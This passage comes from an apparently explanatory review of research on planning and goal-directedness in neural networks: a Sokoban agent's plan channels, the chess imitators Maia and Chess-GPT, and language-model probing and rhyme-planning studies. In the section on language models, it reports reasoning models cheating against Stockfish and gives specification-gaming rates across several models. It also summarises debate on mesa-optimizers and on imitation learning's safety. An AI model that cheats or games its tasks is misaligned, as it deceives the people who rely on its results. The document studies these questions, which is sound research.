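The researchers wrote only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. But success also depended partly on the "never" labels, especially for the agent's own path, where it fell sharply without them. The intervention therefore worked partly by starting a new plan and partly by making the network treat the short route as blocked.

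Another experiment used 200 blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. The researchers wrote a single arrow at the corridor entrance, meaning that the agent would step there. When they wrote it in the second layer, the agent very often pushed the near box aside and went on to solve the level. The arrow concerned only the agent's own path, so the network must have combined it with information about the box. This is hard to explain if the agent just follows the arrows one by one.

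Results were weaker on ordinary difficult levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of box pushes at thousands of points and succeeded 49% of the time. The agent tended to reject pushes that would get a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82% when they counted a point as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

### How the weights extend and prune a route

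Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers can read the plan without a probe. The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. A route two squares down, then two to the right, appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

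They classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing the state these channels kept from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of plan channels explains part of the difference, but erasing the state of a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The weights between the channels show how a route develops:

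- When the network sees a box or a target, it places the first high numbers next to it.
- One set of weights copies a high number to the next square in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights start a turn, so routes go straight on until something stops them.
- Walls produce negative numbers. The same copying weights carry these back along a route that has hit a wall, which erases its last few squares and allows another route to grow.
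- Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall. When they removed the weights by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. On boards much larger than those used in training, routes faded before they were complete. A 20% increase in the weights that update and maintain the plan let the network solve some levels it had failed. Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and weights.

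The account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than researchers have for look-ahead in Leela's policy network. Nobody has written a new line of play into Leela or explained from its weights how it finds one. But the Sokoban agent is also easier to study. It has about 1.3 million parameters to Leela's 109 million, no opponent interferes with its plans, and its activations are laid out like the board. The same methods might therefore not work as well on a chess network.

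### Did they find a goal?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search by comparing the values of several plans, partly because they had failed to train a probe to read a plan's value.

The 2025 paper nearly reverses this. It presents the agent as an example of what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. On this view, the numbers in the plan channels represent values as well as directions, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent takes the strongest route.

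But a long route gets no lower number than a short one, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because routes grow at a fixed speed, so the shorter one connects first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

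So the numbers mean something like "this route connects a box to a target and nothing blocks it". They separate routes that work from routes that don't, but hardly rank the ones that work. It is debatable whether this is enough for the "explicitly represented" objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. Unlike Stockfish, the Sokoban agent has nothing close to Carlsmith's goal slot, because its preference for targets is built into the same weights that produce the routes.

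The network has a separate output that predicts future reward, but that output helped with training, and the agent doesn't use it to choose moves.

### A habit of drawing routes

The agent solves levels it has never seen, so if it is acting out of habit, the habit would be the general procedure of connecting boxes to targets rather than a particular route.

Bush and colleagues changed some levels partway through. When they added a wall across the planned route, the agent found another way in all five of their published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it took the shortcut in three of five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. Keeping to the longer route looks inflexible, but we would also expect it from an agent whose goal is to get the boxes onto the targets, no matter how long it takes.

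They also showed the network boards with no player, and it still drew routes from boxes to targets. They take this as evidence that it searches for ways to connect the two. One could equally compare the network to a rat that keeps pressing a lever when pressing no longer affects whether food arrives, since no plan can achieve anything on a board without a player. But drawing routes does the network no harm, and a person shown the same board might well start solving it too.

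The best evidence for a goal is that the agent changes its plan while still pursuing the same outcome. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped writing a poor plan into the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. They caution that they had changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the network may still have held the old plan. The blocked corridors also help show what the goal is. With enough time, the agent gives up the quick reward of getting the nearest box onto a target and solves the whole level. If that reward were its only goal, it would still take it when given extra time. This suggests that its earlier failures came from an unfinished plan.

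These experiments mostly changed the agent's route to a destination, not the destination itself. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change which target came next, but succeeded in only about 5% of cases. A researcher could write a false target into the channels that mark targets, but if the agent pushed a box there, this might only show that it had a false belief about where the targets were. To test the goal itself, one could train an agent with red and blue targets and a signal showing which colour earns the reward, then switch the signal after the agent has planned its routes. A goal-directed agent should immediately change its routes to lead to the other colour, without further training.

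## Maia and Chess-GPT: networks trained to imitate players

Maia and Chess-GPT learned to predict human chess players' next moves, including their mistakes. They were never rewarded for winning, whereas the Sokoban agent was rewarded for solving levels. They still play to win, more or less, because most of the people they copy were trying to win. A network that copies human moves can choose a move without estimating who will win, unlike Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, which learned to copy Stockfish's estimates of who would win.

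### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, which adapts Leela's network design to learn from human games on Lichess. Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicts the next move without external search.

Weakened engines are poor at predicting human moves. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far Stockfish could search, it still predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players. Each Maia network, by contrast, does best on players near the rating it was trained on. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia matches up to 53% of human moves, compared with around 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

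Maia can also predict mistakes. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen open to capture, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. Maia could not do this if weak players just mixed good moves with random errors.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest version, Maia-3. On 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the same person may play different moves in the same position.

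Maia-3 receives both players' ratings as part of its input. It turns a rating r into a list of 128 numbers by mixing two lists that it learned in training:

input(r) = (1 − r/5000) · weak + (r/5000) · strong.

A user can therefore ask for a stronger or weaker player without changing any weights. The network also takes the seven previous positions as input, which substantially improves its predictions. Monroe and colleagues suggest this helps because earlier moves reveal a player's plans.

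### Chess-GPT

Chess-GPT is a small language model that learned chess entirely from written game records, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two versions, with 8 and 16 layers, trained on 16 million Lichess games. The network received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and had to predict the next character. The larger version makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and usually beats Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. All 100 games that Karvonen sampled differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model isn't repeating memorized games.

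Probes on the larger network identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights. To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen chose a piece it was about to move and erased that piece from the network's activations without changing the game record. The network's next moves were then legal on a board without that piece 92% of the time, up from about 41% without the edit.

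Another probe tested for the players' skill, which the game records don't include. It distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Estimating skill helps with prediction because strong and weak players make different moves.

Karvonen then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make the network play like a weaker one. The table shows the share of points each version scored against Stockfish's weakest setting in 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

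| Network and starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the skill vector barely helps when games begin from the normal starting position. Karvonen attributes this to the training data, in which the average player is rated 1690, already better than the network can play. When games begin with 20 random moves, adding the vector multiplies the larger network's score by 2.6. Karvonen suggests that the random moves lead the network to predict the moves of weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation, although a probe trained on ordinary games might give that label to any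 unusual game.

### Turning up the rating

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines what happens inside Maia-3 when a user asks for a stronger player. The version tested has 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. Litman kept the weights fixed and raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100.

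The main test used forks, in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at the same time. Litman collected 500 positions for each of four forking pieces. At every rating, Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the fork's score changed. The average depth of the heads that mattered is

depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect,

where the sums run over all 128 heads. Between 700 and 2500, this depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at every one of the 18 steps. These figures cover only positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, so the preferred move stayed the same while the computation behind it changed.

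One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount at all ratings. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and end up accounting for 30% of the total effect. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head does a simple calculation, such as locating valuable pieces, while the later ones work out more specific relations between pieces.

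Growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift. As the rating rises, the network's most probable blunders become less likely, but their depth still increases by 0.21 to 0.32 layers.

The puzzle results give little reason to connect deeper layers with later moves in the game, although Litman notes that human players also plan further ahead as they improve. Litman measured how much more the depth rose for a puzzle's solution than for the best other move. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one turn, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three. If the extra depth came from looking further ahead, the difference should have been larger for longer mates.

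### Goal, competence or prediction?

Asking Maia-3 for a stronger player changes whose move the network predicts, and therefore how much of its ability shows in its play. The weights stay the same, so the network gains no new abilities. The goal it imitates doesn't change either, because a player rated 700 usually wants to win as much as one rated 2500.

This makes it hard to say that the network itself has the goal of winning. A player with that goal would use all its ability at every setting. Chess-GPT is an even clearer case because nobody asks it to play badly. After a random opening, it plays much worse than it can, apparently because weak play usually follows such moves. A person who took over a badly played game and wanted to win would try just as hard as usual.

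One could say instead that the network simulates a player who wants to win. This fits the results, but it attributes the goal to the network together with its input, and a different input could produce a player with a different goal.

Training a network to predict moves doesn't necessarily make predicting well its goal. If Maia had that goal, it might steer its games towards simple positions where the next moves are easy to guess. Training doesn't reward this, because the games Maia learns from are already over and its predictions can't affect them.

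### What the definitions say

MEG gives a good imitator of strong players a high score for the goal of winning, because it is calculated only from the moves. Another explanation of the moves is that the system plays like humans of a certain rating. Suppose one of 20 legal moves wins. Among weaker players, 30% find it, 60% fall for a tempting capture, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 18 moves. Among strong players, 95% find it and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19. The table shows how much better, in nats, each explanation predicts a perfect imitator's moves than random guessing does.

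| Explanation | Copying weaker players | Copying strong players |
|---|---|---|
| It is trying to win | 0.32 | 2.65 |
| It plays as these humans do | 1.81 | 2.65 |

The two explanations do equally well for the imitator of strong players, but the human explanation does much better for the imitator of weaker players because it predicts the tempting capture. The weaker players themselves would get the same two scores, though, and they are trying to win. A better fit to human moves therefore can't show that a system lacks that goal.

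Under a mechanistic definition, a network is goal-directed if it represents a goal and uses that representation to select its moves. Maia-3 has an output that predicts the result of the game, but it plays from its move probabilities and doesn't use that output to compare moves. It could still have learned an internal preference for winning, but studies so far haven't identified one.

### Copying someone who plans

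In a note added to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah says that agents are not goal-directed themselves if they show goal-directed behaviour because they are looking at some other agent. Shah argues that an assistant that pursues whatever its user pursues will drop a goal as soon as the user does, so it was never really directed at that goal.

A commenter objected that a network trained once would keep pursuing the old goal. Shah, who had in mind a system that keeps learning, agreed. Maia stops learning after training, so if everyone on Lichess started trying to lose, it would keep playing to win until someone retrained it. Shah's argument therefore applies to Maia together with its training process, and is less convincing for the network alone.

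The opposing view is that a network that imitates a planner well enough must itself plan. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, argues that a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should come to approximate the process behind human decisions, which includes planning. The approximation probably won't be exact. If humans plan only a limited way ahead, for example, the network might learn to plan without that limit, which Krueger worries could be dangerous.

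Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a network capable enough to be dangerous should also be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. Human plans are a bit lazy, and a network that replaced them with optimal ones would predict its training data badly. They also point out that part of a network can work out someone's plan without carrying it out.

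That last distinction matters less in chess. When Maia plays, a program makes each move the network predicts, so if the network works out a plan, the program carries it out. But the plan is still a human one, with human mistakes, which supports Cohen and Hutter's main point.

It is unclear how much planning a network needs to imitate human players. Allie, the best predictor before Maia-3, matched 55.7% of human moves without external search and 55.9% with it, according to Monroe and colleagues. This suggests that external search adds little. However, the test games were fast, so people had little time to plan, and Allie might already look ahead internally. Maia-3, like Leela, has one token per square, so researchers could test it for internal look-ahead with the patching method that Jenner and colleagues used.

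### When the human move loses

The two views make different predictions about positions where human players are likely to miss the winning move. A tester could collect positions that hundreds of players at one rating have faced, where only one move wins and most players chose the same losing move. The tester would then set Maia-3 to that rating and compare the probability it gives the winning move with the share of players who played it.

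If the two numbers agree, the network is predicting people, as Cohen and Hutter would expect. If the network gives the winning move too much probability, and the excess grows with the length of the win, it may, as Krueger suggests, have learned to plan further ahead than the people it copies.

The comparison has to use probabilities, because a program that always plays its most likely move can be stronger than the people it copies. If 40% of players find the win and the other 60% are spread across a dozen different mistakes, the winning move is the most likely one, and the program plays it every time.

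Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the network, at a low rating, is more like a weak player trying to win or a strong player describing a weak one. To find out, the tester could raise the rating to 2500 and keep only the positions where the network now finds the win. The tester could then use a probe to check whether the network's activations at the low rating also represent the win. The probe would need to do better than one given only the board.

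If the network represented the win but still favoured the losing move, it would be hard to argue that it was trying to win. If it didn't represent the win, it would be more like a real beginner, who wants to win but doesn't see how. Litman's results offer some support for the second possibility, because the later heads have much less effect on knight forks at low ratings. But removing a head measures only its influence on the move's score, so those heads might still detect the fork at a rating of 700 without the rest of the network using that information.

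## Language models: what tests of plans and goals have found

A language model writes text one token at a time. When developers connect it to other software, its text can also move a chess piece, edit a file or send a message. Researchers have begun to test such models for plans and goals, but without several of the conveniences of board games.

A language model usually gets its goal from a prompt, and its training may have given it others. When the task is to write a report, there is no perfect player to compare the model with. Jenner and colleagues also knew to look on h4 for Leela's future rook move, but researchers have no corresponding square to examine for a word that a language model will write ten tokens from now.

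Like Maia, language models first learn to imitate people, in their case by predicting text that people have written. An apparent goal may therefore belong to the kind of writer the model is imitating. Developers then train the models further with rewards, for example for correct answers, which makes them a little more like the Sokoban agent.

Language models given the goal of winning at chess sometimes cheat. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research gave models losing positions against Stockfish. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, cheated in a substantial fraction of games, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after a hint that normal play would fail. Such training may encourage cheating more generally, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning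 Models* (2026) found that it raised the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. Rates vary widely among current models. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates on the same test of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Stockfish has the same nominal goal as the models in Palisade's experiment, but it can't cheat because it can only output moves.

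### Does a model use the abilities it has?

MEG can't distinguish a weak player who is trying hard from a strong one who is holding back. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. Their score for a task is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of random actions, and R_able is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

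The tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It isn't told the heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. The readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres tall, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about a third of the time. Measuring each nine times and averaging the readings reduces this to about a tenth of the time.

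To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the simpler task of working out the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time adding errors from this record to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that came out tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17, and the model's own towers 16.5, the model scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

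Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. The environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The hardest version also hid the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, all much weaker than current ones. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall may have been within the margin of error. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers without taking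 any more.

The goal-directedness score measures something different from performance. GPT-4o could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide which towers to build, so its score was lower. The models kept roughly the same ranking from task to task. Long conversations don't explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one by one in a single conversation.

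One could apply the same method to chess by measuring how well a player solves puzzles and using that to predict the player's results in games. But anyone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, so even a player trying hard in games would probably fall short of the prediction. The block tasks may have a similar problem, since a prompt that asks only for a height makes it obvious that accuracy matters. The method also assumes that the player tries fully in the ability test, because a grandmaster who held back in both the puzzles and the games would get a perfect score.

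A low score also does not mean that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, and taking few measurements serves both aims. KataGo similarly gives up some safety for points, and its code shows how it weighs the two, but nobody can look up how much accuracy a language model will give up for a shorter answer.

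Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prompt to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them somewhat worse. Chess-GPT similarly plays worse after a random opening. A network trained on human writing might put in less work after a discouraging prompt because people respond to discouragement that way.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on a task that restored most of the conveniences of a board game. The model had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible on square grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. It received the whole grid as text, with one symbol and one token for each square, and reasoned briefly in writing before each step. The prompt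 stated the goal, and an ordinary search program could find the best steps.

The model chose a best step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always chose a best step on grids without inner walls, but did so only 67% of the time in mazes with no alternative routes.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by mirroring them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance. A model that had only learned to favour one direction would have failed this test. Chess allows few such changes because pawns move only forwards, and Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, may be harder than ordinary chess.

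The researchers had also tried hiding most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to dead ends it had already seen, and even GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, returned to known dead ends. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the goal or the ability to reach it.

### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong steps led towards the key.

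This resembles the contingency tests psychologists use on animals, because fetching the key no longer helps. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

A simpler possibility is that some of the detours come from a careless reading of the instructions. The prompt for these grids explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Removing this explanation from the prompt would help to distinguish a careless reading from an association with games. If the detours stopped, the instructions were probably responsible.

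A third set of grids had two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. Taking the route with the key did not lengthen the trip, so a preference for that route is weaker evidence of a competing goal than a detour would be. The choice between the routes resembles the choice between a quick checkmate and a slow one.

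### Wrong steps and wrong maps

KataGo's failures looked like false beliefs because its estimates showed that it misjudged the ring of stones. Arghal and colleagues looked for similar evidence in GPT-OSS-20B by trying to decode how the model represented the grid. They trained a probe to predict what each square contained from activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason.

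On grids 11 squares wide, a simple probe got only 39% of squares right. A more powerful probe, with an extra layer, got about 75% right. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Its accuracy fell to 60% after the model had finished reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's activity shifts from describing the grid to choosing the next step.

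They then calculated the best steps on the map the probe had read. On average across the grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's wrong steps were right on this map. This suggests that many of its mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

But a wrong step can be right on a faulty map by chance, so the figure needs a comparison. On an open grid, the goal usually lies diagonally from the agent, and two of the four directions are equally good. Many of the model's mistakes would therefore be right on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze, usually only one direction is right, so such chance matches should be less common. The table shows the results by wall density, where 1.0 means a maze with no alternative routes.

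| Wall density | Steps right on the real grid | Steps right on the decoded map | Wrong steps that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The values in the last column fall as walls are added, as we would expect if luck accounted for much of the result, but they would also fall if the probe decoded walls poorly. Testing the same steps against maps with randomly displaced goals would show how much luck contributes.

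The middle columns also cast doubt on whether the decoded map is what the model believed. At most densities, the model's steps fit that map worse than they fit the real grid, though they should fit it better if the model believed it. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the way they turned a blurred map into a single location each for the goal and the agent. When they allowed several likely locations, the steps fit the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more locations also gives each step more chances to count as right.

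### Reading the route and trying to change it

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten steps all at once. The probe predicted the first step correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time after. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five steps correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak comparison because an agent on a grid often takes several steps in the same direction. A probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would beat random guessing. GPT-OSS-20B received one token per square, so researchers could instead try probes for the direction of movement on each square. Such probes worked well on the Sokoban agent.

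Finally, the researchers tried to change the model's steps by patching. They moved the agent or the goal so that a different step was best, then copied the model's activity on one version of the grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the step in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did, either at the grid symbols or at the token just before the answer. But copying every layer at every grid symbol is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so this doesn't show how the model uses its map.

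In Leela, by contrast, patching just one square in one layer often made the winning move much less likely. Arghal and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B spreads the relevant information across layers. Another possible explanation is that the probes decode information that has little influence on the model's choice. The decoded map is therefore weaker evidence of belief than KataGo's estimates, which its search uses directly to choose moves.

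### Planning a rhyme

Language models seem to plan some of their text. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second ending in "like a starving rabbit".

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. They could also insert a different word, and the model would write a line that led up to it. Like h4 in the chess puzzle, the line break holds information about a later step. The evidence is stronger than for Leela in one respect, because the researchers inserted a new plan and the model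 carried it out, as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent did.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests the same couplet on another model, Google's small Gemma-2-2B. The paper counts a model as planning only if a feature points to a particular later word, and suppressing that feature early on removes the word, changes the very next token, and changes at least one token in between. Gemma ended the couplet with "a crunchy habit", but no feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, so it seems to have found the rhyme at the last moment.

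The same model did plan in some programming tasks, including one where it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item of each. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add an instruction about which item to use. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the "1" later in that instruction, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Elsewhere it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.

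### When a model has the word but not the plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word, which they call forward planning, and to write suitable words before it, which they call backward planning. They point out that predicting the later word from the model's activity isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its output far ahead, but the model needs no plan.

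In the simplest test, five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate a word like "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and switching off its features for the planned word made it write "an" less often.

The middle-sized models sometimes contained features for the right word but still wrote "a". Multiplying the activity of these features by five made the models write "an" much more often. In a similar test, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". This is a mild version of Leela's overridden solutions, although the likely cause here is that "a" is far more common than "an".

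In tests on rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger models often switched to the new rhyme. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhyme. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the words in the original line did. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it found a rhyme about as often after either line. The model evidently kept track of the rhyme sound without building the line around a particular word.

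### Where is the plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used simpler methods than Lindsey and colleagues and found that steering could change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, then tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters to find where the information is located.

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, especially in the larger models. To test whether the models used the information at that point, Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from the line break of a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines then took the other rhyme. The swap had almost no effect in any other model, even where probes could predict the rhyme. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout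 the second line.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried between the two positions made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing all the activity at the line break. The heads resemble Leela's L12H12, which moves information about the third move back to the first, but they move information forwards, from a word already in the text.

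These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different models and meant different things by planning. Gemma-2-2B is a small model, and most of the other models don't seem to settle on a rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui also looked for a change in rhyme, not for a particular word. A model can register that a line has to rhyme with "fright" without choosing "night" and writing towards it, much as a chess player can see that the enemy king is exposed without finding the moves that lead to checkmate. Only choosing a word and writing towards it clearly meets Hanna and Ameisen's standard, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best example so far.

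Even a confirmed plan reveals little about goals. In chess, we know that a move such as rook to h4 is a step towards checkmate. A language model that plans to write "rabbit" as a rhyme is also taking a step in a task, one set by the prompt, but the plan would look the same whether the model was trying to please the user or simply continuing the poem as a poet would.

### A classifier for goal-directedness

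Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in a model's activations without knowing the goal. They compared three ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second assigns random rewards to all the situations in a small world and finds a policy that earns nearly as much as possible. The third puts rewards in only a few situations, so that a good policy has to head for distant ones. They regard policies of the third kind as the most goal-directed.

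Their measure is the ratio of two probabilities, for example

G(π) = P(π | few rewards) / P(π | many rewards).

If both methods are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives a probability p that the policy π came from the first, the ratio is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of each text, and others from a single random token. A classifier trained on the copies' activations learned to tell the two groups apart. It then ranked models trained on a different set of problems in the expected order: one-token training first, then ten-token training, then training on every token.

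The classifier detects a difference in training, but this difference probably has little to do with goals. A random token in a solution isn't a distant aim. Averaged over many texts, learning from one random token should push a model in much the same direction as learning from all of them, but with more noise. The classifier may therefore be measuring how thoroughly a model has learned the material. Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that researchers using such methods collect examples of goal-directed systems and hope that a probe will generalise from them.

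Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer is a counterexample to the link between sparse rewards and goals, because it plays to win although it learned from a score for every legal move. A fairer test of the classifier would use networks whose goals we know, such as chess networks trained to win, to lose or to imitate weak players. If the classifier grouped these networks by how much feedback they received and not by whether they had a goal, it would not be measuring goal-directedness.

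### What watching a model can't settle

The alternative is to infer more from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far observers can predict what an agent will do in a new setting from watching it in another. They made generous assumptions: the agent always takes the action it expects to be best, observers know what it is trying to maximise, and it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where they have watched it.

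The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, A helps half of the patients with healthy blood pressure, and B helps all of them. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. In the new setting, the patients also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The observations don't reveal how patients will respond when a drug has changed their blood pressure, so they don't establish that B is still the better choice. The table gives two models of the world that fit all the observations equally well.

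| What the AI might believe | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, with the new drug | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model, with the new drug | 80% | 40% | A |

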